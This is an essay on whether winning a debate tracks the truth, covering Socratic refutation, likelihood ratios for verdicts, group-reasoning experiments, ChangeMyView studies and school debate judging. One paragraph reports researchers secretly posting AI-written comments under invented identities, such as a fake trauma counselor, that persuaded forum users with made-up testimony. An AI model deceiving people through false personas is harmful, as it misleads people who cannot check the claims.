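# Debate as a way to find the truth: persuading the opponent or scoring with the judges

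## What it can mean to win a debate

In a debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a stated question, usually under rules that fix who speaks when and for how long, while somebody else listens. Schools run competitive debates, and broadcasters stage debates before elections. Many people also treat debate as a way to find out which answer is correct. How well that works depends a good deal on what "winning" means, and people use the word in several senses.

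A debater is a person (or, in some recent experiments, an AI system) who argues for one side. Some debaters believe what they argue. Others defend an assigned side and would have argued the opposite just as hard if assigned to it. Either way, a debater wants to win and usually knows more about the question than the listeners do, including the weak spots in his or her own case. The judge hears both sides and must give a verdict. A judge may want to find the correct answer or may only want to apply the contest's rules fairly, and those aims can favor different debaters. The audience listens too, but doesn't have to decide by set rules. Some audience members come to learn, and many come to watch their own side do well.

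Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another in conversation, sorts exchanges of arguments by what the participants are trying to do, and debate is only one kind. In a quarrel, according to Walton in *Informal Logic*, each person attacks the other by any means, fair or not. In a negotiation, parties with conflicting interests bargain toward a settlement, and neither has to believe that anything in particular is true. An inquiry, such as the official investigation of an air crash, starts from a lack of knowledge, and its members cooperate to prove or disprove a hypothesis from premises they all accept as established. In what Walton calls persuasion dialogue, two people with conflicting opinions each try to prove a thesis from premises the other accepts. A debate differs from all of these because a third party decides it. The debaters speak to each other but try to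 win over the judge or the audience. Walton concludes that, since the purpose is a verbal victory, a fallacy or a personal attack is a good idea if it helps to win. He still ranks debate above the quarrel, because the person who decides is not the one under attack and because some debates have rules against the worst tactics. A listener who mistakes a debate for an inquiry will assume that the debaters were required to be careful about their premises, when they were not.

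### Four outcomes

Krabbe (2009), in *Winning and Losing for Arguers*, takes two senses of "winning" from the dictionary. In the victory sense, someone defeats an adversary in a struggle. In the benefit sense, someone obtains something, and both parties to an argument can win in this sense if both come away understanding more. Goddu (2009), in *Commentary on Erik C. W. Krabbe’s “Winning and Losing for Arguers”*, replies that "Hillary won the debate" can only mean a victory, because a debate is not something anyone can obtain, like a medal or a million dollars. Goddu prefers to call the benefits of arguing "gains" instead of using the word "winning" for them. That seems right about the English, but it does not settle what counts as a victory in a debate, and at least four different results could.

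One way to win a debate is to persuade the opponent. Krabbe quotes a strict definition from the argumentation theorist Michael Gilbert, in which the opponent gives up his own view and commits himself to the proponent's claim. (Socrates demanded this kind of assent in Plato's dialogues.) Gilbert adds that this outcome is uncommon, and that arguers more often compromise or realize that continuing is futile. *How To Lose An Argument* (1998) describes the same ideal, in which the converted opponent from then on believes or acts as the winner dictates, and asks whether something is wrong with this picture.

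Winning a debate can mean that a judge awards the win, by whatever standard the contest sets. In school and university competitions, many judges decide by the flow, their written record of every argument and reply. The judge is ruling on what the debaters did in the debate, and so can vote for a debater whose conclusion the judge thinks is false.

One way to win a debate is to change the audience's minds. The organizers poll the listeners before and after the debate, and the debater whose share of the audience grew more wins. By this measure, called the audience swing, a debater can win even if most listeners still disagree with them at the end.

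Finally, a listener's belief may become more accurate. If the belief is a probability that the answer to the question is yes, it becomes more accurate by moving toward 100 percent when the answer is yes, or toward 0 percent when the answer is no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) treats improving beliefs and persuading people as separate functions of arguing, and warns that the two can conflict, because an incorrect but seductive argument can leave people with less accurate beliefs than they had before.

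Reports of real debates tend to blur these results together. After a Dutch election debate in November 2006 between the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, and his challenger Wouter Bos, one broadcaster announced in a headline that Bos had beaten Balkenende. Krabbe traced the claim to a poll of 1,342 people, of whom 50 percent named Bos the winner and 46 percent Balkenende. A four-point lead in a sample of that size could easily be chance. A studio jury picked Balkenende because he seemed more confident. Among people who had meant to vote for a third party, the Socialists, 19 percent now said they would vote for Bos's party, which is evidence of a shift, but only in that part of the audience. Krabbe concludes that ordinary language has no single notion of winning a debate and that the verdict is always relative to a particular group of evaluators. He also points out that if winning just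 means that most people say you won, the people polled can only guess what others will answer. They must have some other standard in mind, which readers could not learn from the headline.

The four results are easier to tell apart in an invented case, where the writer can decide what the right answer is. A town's reservoir is losing water, and the council stages a debate on whether the dam leaks. Ana argues that it does, while Ben argues that evaporation in a hot year accounts for the loss instead. Two hundred residents attend, and a retired debating coach judges.

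Ben presents a calculation of how much water must have evaporated in the sun. Ana runs short of time and never answers it. The judge treats unanswered arguments as conceded and gives Ben the win. When the residents arrived, 60 of them thought the dam leaked, 100 thought it didn't and 40 had no opinion. When they leave, the numbers are 90, 96 and 14. Ana's share has grown from 30 to 45 percent and Ben's has slipped from 50 to 48, so the audience has shifted toward Ana, although a count taken only at the end would favor Ben. Both debaters are exactly as sure as before, so neither has won by persuading the other.

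Suppose one resident arrived thinking there was a 50 percent chance of a leak and left thinking it was 70 percent. A month later, engineers pour dye into the reservoir. If the dye turns up in the stream below the dam, the resident's belief became more accurate that evening. If the dam proves sound, the same speeches and reasoning led the resident further from the truth. Anyone in the hall could have recorded the verdict, the vote and the debaters' stubbornness that night, but these are the same in both cases and don't show whether the residents' beliefs became more accurate.

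### Real winners and mere winners

The philosopher Andrew Aberdein (2015) distinguishes winning a debate from being right. In a presidential address to the Florida Philosophical Association, he considered arguments in front of an audience, which a debater wins by convincing that audience. He set aside private arguments, where it is hard to say whether anyone has won, and assumed that the question has a right answer. He calls a winner who is right a "real winner" and one who is wrong a "mere winner." A "real loser" is a loser who is wrong, and a "mere loser" is one who is right.

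Ana moved the residents in her direction, so by the audience's reaction she is a real winner if the dam leaks and a mere winner if it doesn't. The same labels apply to a judge's verdict. Ben won with the judge, so by that standard he is a mere winner if the dam leaks. Two opponents can therefore both win the same debate, one as a real winner by one standard and the other as a mere winner by another.

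Aberdein says that real losers lose "deservedly", by which he means only that their position is objectively wrong. He contrasts this with a looser sense in which people deserve to lose when the current evidence is against them. Aristarchus, the ancient Greek astronomer who held that the earth goes round the sun, had little evidence for it, so in the looser sense he perhaps deserved to lose to Ptolemy, who put the earth at the center. In Aberdein's sense, Aristarchus was a mere loser, because he was right. A judge who rules for the side with the better evidence may do the job perfectly and still produce a mere winner, so the existence of mere winners does not prove that judges are careless or audiences foolish.

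Unlike a debate, a chess game has no outside truth for its result to match or miss, so, as Aberdein points out, every winner at chess is a real winner. He uses the comparison to answer a story about a noble chess player who warns his opponent against a blunder and so throws away the match. Aberdein thinks a philosopher who gives the same kind of warning risks very little, because the philosopher can lose only a hollow victory. This argument is persuasive about people who want to be right, but less persuasive about a debater who has been assigned a side and wants a trophy, since a hollow victory earns the same trophy as a real one.

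Aberdein adds in his footnotes that some winners are in the right but win only because the other side argued badly or the audience was incompetent. He calls them "Gettier" winners, after Edmund Gettier, the philosopher who described people whose beliefs are reasonable but true only by luck. Suppose the dam leaks and the residents moved toward Ana only because Ben had lost his notes and stammered. Ana is in the right and has won, so hers is a real win. A real win would otherwise be evidence of being right, but the residents would have moved just as far if the dam had been sound, and for that reason Aberdein denies that a Gettier win is such evidence. There are also Gettier losers, who are in the wrong but lose only because they argued badly or the audience was incompetent.

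None of these labels helps someone listening to a debate, because knowing that a win is real requires already knowing the answer to the question. The listener can observe only the bare win, so the useful question is how often wins of that kind go to the side that is right.

### What a verdict is worth as evidence

Courts face a similar problem with testimony and blood tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the standard rule for it, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

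*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

The prior odds are the odds a person gives one hypothesis against another before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

Suppose that under some debate procedure the correct side wins 60 percent of debates, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A listener who knows nothing about the dam starts at even odds that it is sound, then learns only that the judge ruled for Ben. The chance of that verdict was 60 percent if the dam is sound and 40 percent if it leaks. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60/40, or 1.5, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1. This one verdict should raise the listener's probability that the dam is sound from 50 percent to only 60 percent.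 For comparison, a blood match that one innocent person in twenty would share by coincidence has a likelihood ratio of about 20.

A listener's belief after the verdict depends on their belief before it. The table shows how strongly a listener should believe the winning side's answer after one verdict, for procedures of different quality.

| Debates in 100 that the correct side wins | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the verdict, starting from 50% | Belief after the verdict, starting from 10% |
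|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 40% | 7% |
| 50 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 60 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 75 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 90 | 9 | 90% | 50% |

When a debater wins with a claim that was very unlikely to begin with, the claim usually remains unlikely, even if the judge is good. Ignoring a claim's starting probability is a common mistake called the base rate fallacy.

Judge accuracy (the share of verdicts that match the correct answer) can also hide a difference between the two sides. If the side arguing yes speaks last, and wins 80 of 100 debates when it is right and 60 of 100 when it is wrong, the judge is correct 60 percent of the time over an even mix of questions. But a yes verdict is only 80/60 times as likely when yes is right as when it is wrong, so it should raise an undecided listener's confidence in yes from 50 to 57 percent. A no verdict, which goes against the side that usually wins,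 is 40/20 times as likely when no is right as when it is wrong, so it should raise the same listener's confidence in no from 50 to 67 percent.

At 50 wins in 100 the ratio is 1 and the verdict leaves the odds unchanged, because both sides win equally often whatever the truth. The verdict is also uninformative if the side arguing yes wins 70 percent of the time whether or not it is right. Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He calls violence, rhetoric and slick documentaries "symmetric weapons" because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right, so someone who relies on them can win only by coincidence. He thinks logical debate is asymmetric and favors the truth, but only if both people have chosen to take part, each accepts that the other might convince them, and no crowd is cheering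 them on to score points. A debate in front of two hundred residents fails at least the last condition.

Even if a verdict is irrelevant to the question being debated, it may be decent evidence about which debater prepared better. A listener who can check the arguments has more evidence than the verdict alone. If Ana mentioned that the reservoir kept falling through the winter, when little water evaporates, that fact is relevant to the dam question whatever the judge thought of it.

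Several verdicts are stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. If three separate debates, each with a ratio of 1.5, all go the same way, the ratios multiply to about 3.4, and a listener who began at even odds should end at 77 percent. Three judges listening to the same debate don't give independent verdicts, because Ana's failure to answer the evaporation argument would influence all three. Once one judge's verdict is known, the other two add little or nothing.

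The same arithmetic applies to Gettier wins. Suppose that 80 of 100 debates are decided by which debater stumbles, and that both sides stumble equally often, so the correct side and the wrong side each win 40. In the other 20, the better case wins, and it is always the correct one. The correct side then wins 60 of 100 debates, the same respectable-looking record as before, but two-thirds of those wins are Gettier wins. A listener who saw that a stumble decided the debate should use the record for such debates, which is 40 to 40, and not change his or her mind at all. If people defending false claims stumble more often, perhaps because they have fewer good things to say, then a stumble is some evidence, but only a count of debates with known answers could show how much.

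## Winning by the opponent's agreement

The best-known defense of judging an argument by the opponent's agreement is in Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), a dialogue about rhetoric. Socrates and a young rhetorician named Polus disagree about whether a person can do wrong and be happy. Polus thinks the example of Archelaus settles it. Archelaus murdered his uncle, cousin and seven-year-old half-brother, became ruler of Macedonia and went unpunished. When Socrates won't concede anything, Polus says that Socrates really agrees with him and just doesn't want to admit it.

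Socrates answers that Polus is trying to refute him the way people do in a law court, where the side with more reputable witnesses wins. He grants that almost everybody in Athens would testify for Polus, and even suggests some distinguished families to call. But he thinks such testimony is worthless for getting at the truth, because many false witnesses can defeat a man who is right. Polus tries to refute him by describing a failed plotter's death under torture, then by laughing, and finally by telling him to ask anyone in the room. Socrates wants only one witness, "the man himself with whom I find myself arguing." He holds Polus to the same rule, so Polus has achieved nothing either until Socrates agrees with him.

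The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses this passage in her book *Open Socrates* (2025). In an excerpt published in Nautilus as *The Pretense of Political Debate*, she argues that debate always aims to convince a third party, which turns the question of which idea is true into a contest over who is more persuasive. Socrates, by contrast, needs only the vote of the person who disagrees with him, and he would count it an even greater victory if that person convinced him instead.

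### Why one opponent might outweigh a crowd

Plato never has Socrates spell out why a single opponent's assent should be worth more than a crowd's. A reconstruction needs roughly these premises:

1. The opponent believes the opposite and would like to go on believing it, so he has a stronger motive than anyone in the crowd to find a flaw in the argument.
2. If the argument has a flaw, he is able to find it.
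3. He says what he actually thinks.
4. If a motivated, able and honest critic finds no flaw, there probably isn't one.

The opponent's assent is therefore good evidence for the conclusion. The crowd's assent is worse evidence because its members have not examined the argument. They may also have picked up their opinions from one another, in which case a thousand of them count for little more than one. A speaker who needs their approval also has a reason to tell them what they like to hear. Lévystone (2020), in *Socrates’ Versatile Rhetoric and the Soul of the Crowd*, traces most of what Plato dislikes about rhetoric to the audience, because the orator has to flatter the crowd and ends up as its slave.

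Later in the dialogue Socrates comes close to stating some of these premises. He tells a third opponent, Callicles, that a good tester needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness, and that because Callicles has all three, whatever they agree on must be true. He is probably being ironic about Callicles, but the conditions are sensible. Lévystone thinks that Socratic conversation requires goodwill and honesty but not knowledge, since Socrates constantly says he has none. That may be enough for looking for the truth together, but a listener who wants to treat one party's assent as evidence also needs that party to have knowledge, because an honest opponent who can't spot a bad argument will agree to it.

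### What Polus agreed to

Polus starts by saying that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but that doing wrong is "fouler," Lamb's word for more shameful. Socrates asks whether what is fouler is also more evil. Polus says it isn't, so Socrates has to go the long way round. Polus accepts each of these steps in turn:

1. People call a thing fair because it gives pleasure or benefit or both, and foul because of pain or evil.
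2. So if one foul thing is fouler than another, it exceeds the other in pain, in evil or in both.
3. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it.
4. Doing wrong does not exceed suffering it in pain, because wrongdoers are not in more pain than their victims.
5. So doing wrong must exceed suffering it in evil, which means that it is worse.

Socrates then asks whether Polus would choose the greater evil, and Polus says he wouldn't. Socrates asks whether anybody would. "I think not, by this argument at least," Polus says, and Socrates says that Polus's vote alone is enough for him.

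The method has an advantage over a speech because Polus can stop the argument at any step, as he did once, when Socrates tried to go straight from "fouler" to "more evil." A listener can also see which claims the conclusion depends on.

Even so, Polus may have missed a flaw. *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005), a post on a blog about ancient philosophy, sets out the scholar Gregory Vlastos's objection that "painful" is a relative term, so Socrates has to specify who feels the pain. When Socrates explained why bodies are fair, he was talking about the viewer's pleasure, but by step 4 he is talking about the pain of the wrongdoer and the victim. If a foul act is painful to witness, Polus could have replied that doing wrong is fouler because it pains the onlookers more, and the argument would not have shown that doing wrong is worse.

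According to *Challenge Reiterated* (2005), on the same blog, Vlastos called the refutation "hollow" and judged that Socrates had beaten Polus but not his view. The blogger believes there is a good reply, and some other defenders regard the argument as incomplete rather than fallacious. But if Vlastos is right, Socrates fully met his own standard with an argument that doesn't work. He would then be, in Aberdein's terms, at best a Gettier winner, helped by a weak opponent.

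The format may have contributed. Socrates insisted on short answers, which favor the questioner. He had offered Polus a turn at asking, and Polus handled it badly. Socrates remarks that Polus is well trained in rhetoric but has neglected disputation. A person who can answer only yes or no, in a kind of argument he hasn't practiced, may miss the flaw even if he has every motive to find it.

### Shame, pride and shared mistakes

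Callicles explains Polus's defeat differently. He says Polus didn't really think that doing wrong was fouler than suffering it, but was ashamed to say so in company. Polus had made the same complaint about Socrates' first opponent, the famous orator Gorgias, saying he was ashamed to deny that he could teach his pupils justice and then contradicted himself. Socrates more or less accepts this, telling Callicles that Gorgias and Polus were so bashful that each contradicted himself in front of a large company. This is awkward for Socrates, who had said he was ignoring the crowd, because its presence affected his opponents' agreement, the only vote he counted.

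Pride has the opposite effect and makes opponents refuse to concede when they should. The two failures do different damage, as the likelihood ratio from the previous section shows. Suppose an opponent who examines arguments honestly concedes to 30 percent of true conclusions and 5 percent of false ones. His concession has a likelihood ratio of 6, and would raise an undecided listener's confidence in the conclusion from 50 to 86 percent.

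If 20 percent of opponents give in out of embarrassment regardless of the argument, and the rest behave as before, opponents concede to 44 percent of true conclusions and 24 percent of false ones. The ratio drops to about 1.8, and a concession should raise the listener's confidence only to 65 percent. If pride instead halves honest concessions to true and false conclusions alike, to 15 and 2.5 percent, the ratio is still 6, so a proud opponent's concession is as strong evidence as an honest one's. The ratio would fall, however, if pride mostly prevented concessions to good arguments. A refusal to concede is weak evidence in any case, and should lower the listener's confidence from 50 percent to 42 with the honest opponent and to 47 with the proud one.

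An able and honest opponent can still share a false assumption with the person questioning him. Suppose Ana persuades Ben that evaporation can't explain a reservoir's water loss, and that the dam must be leaking. If both trusted a broken gauge, the reservoir may not be losing water at all.

Scholars call a version of this difficulty the problem of the elenchus, or Socratic refutation. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) describes Vlastos's account, in which Socrates claims to prove an opponent's moral thesis false by a single argument but shows only that it conflicts with other things the opponent has accepted. At least one of those beliefs, including the thesis, is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Polus gives up his thesis, while Callicles keeps it and rejects step 3, saying that suffering wrong is fouler by nature and that only convention makes people say otherwise.

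Vlastos thought that Socrates needed an extra assumption to get from consistency to truth. As Potter quotes it in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, the assumption is that anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. If that were so, every false moral belief would eventually lead to a contradiction under questioning, and a person with consistent beliefs would have no false moral ones. In *Plato's Philosopher*, in the London Review of Books, Donald Davidson suggests that Plato regained confidence in the elenchus late in life, with some refinements to the method.

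It is hard to believe that the assumption always holds. A person brought up entirely within a cruel moral code might hold that code quite consistently. The assumption is also only about morality, and nobody would expect Ben's other beliefs to prove that the dam leaks. A weaker version is plausible: most people know enough about a familiar subject that the right questions will expose a conflict between a false belief and something they know.

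### Callard's division of labor

Callard gives a different reason for wanting two people. In *The Socratic Immersive Experience with Agnes Callard*, a Voices of VR interview about her book, she starts from the philosopher William James's 1896 observation that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. They seem the same in hindsight, since anyone who believed a truth also avoided the corresponding falsehood, but they conflict before the answer is known. A person who wants above all to have the truth must take a chance on some answer, while one who wants above all to avoid error should suspend judgment about nearly everything.

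Callard thinks that knowledge requires both committing to a hypothesis and looking for reasons against it. A lucky guess isn't knowledge, and somebody who never commits has nothing to investigate. But once people commit to a hypothesis, they want it to be right and become worse at finding reasons against it. She therefore gives the two jobs to two people. The answerer must propose an answer, and the asker must examine it and refuse to accept it until it is good enough. She says that people in ordinary conversation tend to agree too early, and that these roles help them avoid this.

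The blogger thezvi, in *Book Review*, denies that truth-seeking involves any paradox. He has a point, because James's dilemma is strongest if belief is all or nothing. A person who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the dam leaks has neither asserted it outright nor suspended judgment, and can go on looking for evidence. But Callard's practical point still holds. People attached to an answer may well search badly for its faults whether they express it as a belief or as a probability, and psychologists can test whether they do.

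Her account also implies that Polus' agreement is not a strong test of Socrates' conclusion. In their exchange, Socrates asks the questions even though he has a conclusion to establish, and Polus, whose assent he counts, is busy answering. For it to be a strong test, Polus should have been asking the questions.

### Who gains when the opponent gives in

It seems odd to call someone the loser of a debate for exchanging a false belief for a true one. In his talk *For argument's sake*, the philosopher Daniel Cohen (2013) describes an argument in which one person defends a belief and the other raises every objection she can think of. The defender answers them all, and the objector ends up agreeing. She now has a new and well-examined belief, while the defender has some pleasure and perhaps a better professional reputation, but believes what he believed before. Yet everybody would say that the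 defender won. Cohen blames the habit of thinking of argument as war, which makes learning look like defeat.

Socrates told Gorgias that he would rather be refuted than refute someone else, because it is better to lose one's own false belief than to relieve another person of theirs. Epicurus agreed. *Epicurus on Losing Arguments* (2019) quotes his saying but questions it, because learning from a mistake is good but not having made it is better. People tend to argue about things they have built their lives around, and when they lose, they may conclude only that they defended their view badly. The people who most need Epicurus's advice are therefore the least able to take it. Aberdein agrees with Goddu that a loser who comes out ahead overall has still lost.

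Cohen's puzzle is less puzzling once we consider whether the conclusion is true. If you persuade me, I gain only if the conclusion is true; otherwise I have lost the argument and acquired a false belief. Cohen also underrates what the winner gains. If a capable critic has tried to break my argument and failed, I have new evidence for my belief and should be more confident in it, even though its content hasn't changed.

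Philosophers also disagree about whether arguing has to involve an adversary. In 1999 Trudy Govier distinguished minimal adversariality, which is taking an opposing position, from ancillary adversariality, the hostility that often comes with it. She argued that all argument is at least minimally adversarial. Feminist critics had objected that aggressive argument excludes people and hinders the search for truth. Hundleby (2013) discussed Govier's reply to them in *Aggression, Politeness and Abstract Adversaries*. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, Govier (2021) admitted that her earlier defense had flaws and that she had been too insensitive to gender and culture. Scott Aikin, who thinks argument is adversarial by nature, describes the strongest opposing view as the claim that argument must be cooperative because it is a joint enterprise.

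Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and argumentation*, defends the adversarial side by arguing that people can't choose what to believe and that beliefs have drawbacks, since they affect how people feel and act. Changing someone's belief therefore imposes something on them that they didn't choose, even when the argument ends in agreement. Polus could choose to say "apparently", but he couldn't choose to believe what he was conceding. A spoken concession is better evidence of belief when the speaker has to give something up for it, for instance by acting on it.

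Catarina Dutilh Novaes takes a middle position. She defines adversaries as people pursuing interests that can't both be satisfied, so disagreement alone doesn't make two people adversaries. Two scientists who check each other's work may disagree sharply while both want the correct result, so a skeptical reader can be a collaborator. She thinks an argument should be about as adversarial as the existing conflict, and that pretending to share a goal can silence the weaker party.

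If she is right, the premise about motive needs adjusting. An opponent with something to lose has a motive to look for flaws, but also a motive not to admit it when he finds none. The most informative critic would be someone who disagrees, looks hard for mistakes, and has no stake in the outcome.

### Groups that argue their way to the answer

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, a puzzle that has a known answer but that most people get wrong. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

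The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 can break it, because the rule doesn't say that consonants go with odd numbers. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to college students in a study published in 1998. Only 9 percent of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups of five or six who discussed it and had to agree on an answer. A show of hands would usually have produced a wrong answer, because the wrong answers are so popular. This is about as close as an experiment has come to the dispute between Polus and Socrates over witnesses, and in it most people were wrong on their own, but argument led most groups to the right answer.

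Some groups must have worked out the answer in conversation, because more groups succeeded than were likely to contain someone who already knew it. If 9 percent of people can solve the task alone, a group of five has a 38 percent chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of six has a 43 percent chance. Even if every such person had convinced everyone else, that would account for only about 40 percent of groups. Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos later collected 500 online group discussions of the task. In 43.8 percent of the groups that finished with the correct answer, no member had found it alone.

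The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have built a theory of reasoning partly on results like these. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and evaluate their arguments, rather than to think alone. This would explain why people reasoning alone mostly find support for what they already believe, and why they do better in a group, where others criticize their arguments. The theory resembles Callard's division of labor but draws on psychology.

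Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others directly tested whether people are tougher on other people's arguments than on their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their reasons. Later they evaluated what they took to be other participants' arguments, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer. This is good support for the premise about motive. Participants were also better at telling good arguments from bad when they thought the arguments were someone else's, so they weren't just being hostile to strangers' arguments.

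Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier found in 2014 that arguments explained groups' success better than confidence did. This is evidence against the worry that groups simply follow whoever sounds surest.

The theory has critics. Michael Tomasello holds that people exchange reasons mainly to make good decisions together. In experiments he and his colleagues ran, children exchanged reasons less well when competing than when cooperating. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater have questioned the selection task itself. They argue that turning over the 4 can be a sensible way to gather evidence if people treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world rather than a claim about four cards. Their argument makes the solo failures look less foolish, but it does little to undermine the group result, because the groups still converged on the answer that the instructions call for.

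The experiments can't show that argument works equally well on questions people care about, because nobody's reputation or way of life depends on whether to turn over the 7 card. Groups that start out on the same side of a political issue often come out of a discussion more extreme than they went in, as one would expect if everyone is arguing for the same conclusion and nobody has a motive to criticize the arguments.

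### ChangeMyView

Some people argue about politics and morality under rules that look rather Socratic. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, a user posts an opinion with reasons and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the user's view, even in part, the user awards the commenter a point called a delta and explains what changed. The audience can vote comments up or down, but the delta comes from the person who was persuaded.

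Chenhao Tan and colleagues analyzed more than two years of these discussions in their 2016 paper *Winning Arguments*. The first two commenters to reply were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, although replying early has nothing to do with being right. Some back-and-forth helped, but after five rounds between the same two people the commenter had almost no chance. Successful replies tended to be longer and to use different content words from the original post, which suggests that they brought in something new and fits the idea that people respond to new considerations.

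Reputation isn't part of an argument's content either, though it might reflect a good record. Emaad Manzoor and colleagues studied over a million debates from the forum, where each user's past deltas appear next to their name. They estimated that ten more points of reputation raised the chance of persuading someone by 31 percent relative to the average, after accounting for the text of the arguments. The way the effect varied with the content suggested that readers used reputation as a shortcut when they had too much to process.

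In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counselor. According to their draft report, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The forum's moderators objected when they found out, and the researchers decided not to publish. A poster persuaded by the counselor's experience had believed testimony about events that never happened. The poster had a motive to resist and was probably honest about being persuaded, but had no way to check the testimony.

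None of these studies measures whether the deltas went to the side that was right, because most opinions on the forum have no answer key. The studies do show that people will publicly concede to strangers under favorable rules, although Gilbert thought such concessions were rare. They give no likelihood ratio for a delta, and the reputation result suggests that it would be lower than one might hope from the forum's rules.

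### Which questions agreement can settle

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed in 1986 that a correct answer will win in a group if its supporters can demonstrate it, and they listed four conditions for this. The members must share a system of concepts and rules, such as arithmetic. They need enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer, and those who are right need the ability, time and motivation to explain it. The selection task meets all four conditions. So do most errors in a proof or a computer program, where an opponent can check a single line and cannot reasonably keep denying the mistake.

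An opponent's agreement is strong evidence on such questions, but it becomes weaker as more of the argument rests on things the opponent has to take on trust. If Ana points out that the reservoir kept falling all winter, and Ben looks up the records himself and gives in, a listener should take his concession seriously. If Ben gives in because Ana says that an unnamed engineer told her about a crack, his agreement adds little to the engineer's word. In methods such as double crux and adversarial collaboration, disputants look in advance for something they could both check.

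It is harder to tell what an opponent's agreement shows on moral questions. People can show each other that their beliefs are inconsistent, and an opponent who admits an inconsistency has usually learned something. But Polus and Callicles responded to the same inconsistency by giving up different beliefs, and they had no shared way to decide which of them had chosen correctly. Polus's agreement is fair evidence that his opinions about shame and harm were inconsistent, but much weaker evidence about whether Archelaus was happy.

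## Winning on a judge's scorecard: school and university debate

In competitive debate, two sides argue over a stated question, which American tournaments call a resolution and British-style ones call a motion. A judge marks the winner on a ballot, and neither side has to persuade the other. In the next round, the same debaters may have to defend the opposite answer. Debaters still concede points, as Polus did, but often by accident, because they forgot to reply.

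### Four formats

The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) contains the rules for the main American high school formats. In policy debate, teams of two debate one resolution about what the federal government should do for a whole year. The 2026–27 resolution is about whether the United States should establish national health insurance. The affirmative team usually proposes a specific plan, and the negative team argues that it is worse than current policy or a rival plan. Each debater gives an eight-minute constructive speech to lay out arguments and a five-minute rebuttal. An opponent questions the speaker for three minutes after each constructive speech.

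Lincoln-Douglas debate is one-on-one, and its resolutions call for a value judgment. Public forum has teams of two, shorter speeches, and a topic from the news that changes every month or two.

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) use the British Parliamentary style. Each debate has four teams of two people, with two teams on each side, and each team competes against every other team, including the one on its own side. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), debaters learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate and may not research it or consult a coach. Opponents can interrupt the middle five minutes of a speech with a comment or question of up to 15 seconds, if the speaker lets them. The judges then rank the teams from first to fourth.

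| Format | Debaters | Speaking time per side | Who chooses the sides | Who speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2 against 2 | 26 minutes | The tournament | Affirmative |
| Lincoln-Douglas | 1 against 1 | 13 minutes | The tournament | Affirmative |
| Public forum | 2 against 2 | 13 minutes | The teams, after a coin toss | Depends on the toss |
| British Parliamentary | 4 teams of 2 | 28 minutes | A random draw | Opposition |

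A judge can decide a debate without settling the question the debaters argued about. In policy debate, the negative wins unless the affirmative shows that its plan beats the status quo, so a negative win can mean "not proved" rather than "false." The negative can also win by showing that the plan falls outside the resolution, whether or not the plan is good. In British Parliamentary, the four teams earn three, two, one and zero points in order of rank. If one government team comes first and the other last, each side of the motion has three points, and it is hard to say that either side won.

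### The flow and the dropped argument

A judge in the American formats usually takes notes on a flow, a page with a column for each speech, and writes each reply next to the argument it answers. When the round ends, the judge reads across the page to see how the debaters handled each argument. An empty space means that one side dropped the argument, or failed to address it.

The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for judges at an American tournament, has a strict rule for these empty spaces. A dropped argument is "automatically considered true", even if the judge disagrees with it. A debater who misses the first chance to reply can't reply later. The side that made the argument has to keep repeating it, because the judge ignores anything missing from the final speeches. Dropping an argument doesn't automatically lose the round, since debaters can still argue about which surviving argument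 matters most.

Suppose Ana and Ben debate whether the town should rebuild its dam, using the Lincoln-Douglas speech order. The judge's flow looks like this:

| Argument | Ana, 6 min | Ben, 7 min | Ana, 4 min | Ben, 6 min | Ana, 3 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | A new dam saves $200,000 a year | The old dam may be sound | It leaked all winter | | Repeats the $200,000 |
| Cost | | The town can't afford it | A state grant covers it | | |
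| Traffic | | Trucks will block Main Street | They can use the quarry road | | |
| Herons | | Noise scares off the herons, birdwatchers stay away, and the town loses $300,000 a year | | Ana never answered this, and $300,000 is more than $200,000 | "There are no birdwatchers!" |

The judge has lived in the town for thirty years and has never met a birdwatcher, but under the guide that doesn't matter. The heron argument is easily the worst in the round, but Ana's only reply to it came one speech too late, so the judge has to accept that the town would lose $300,000 a year. Ben gave up on everything else, so the judge also accepts the $200,000 in savings, and votes for Ben. Ana would probably have won if she had spent five seconds on the herons in her second speech.

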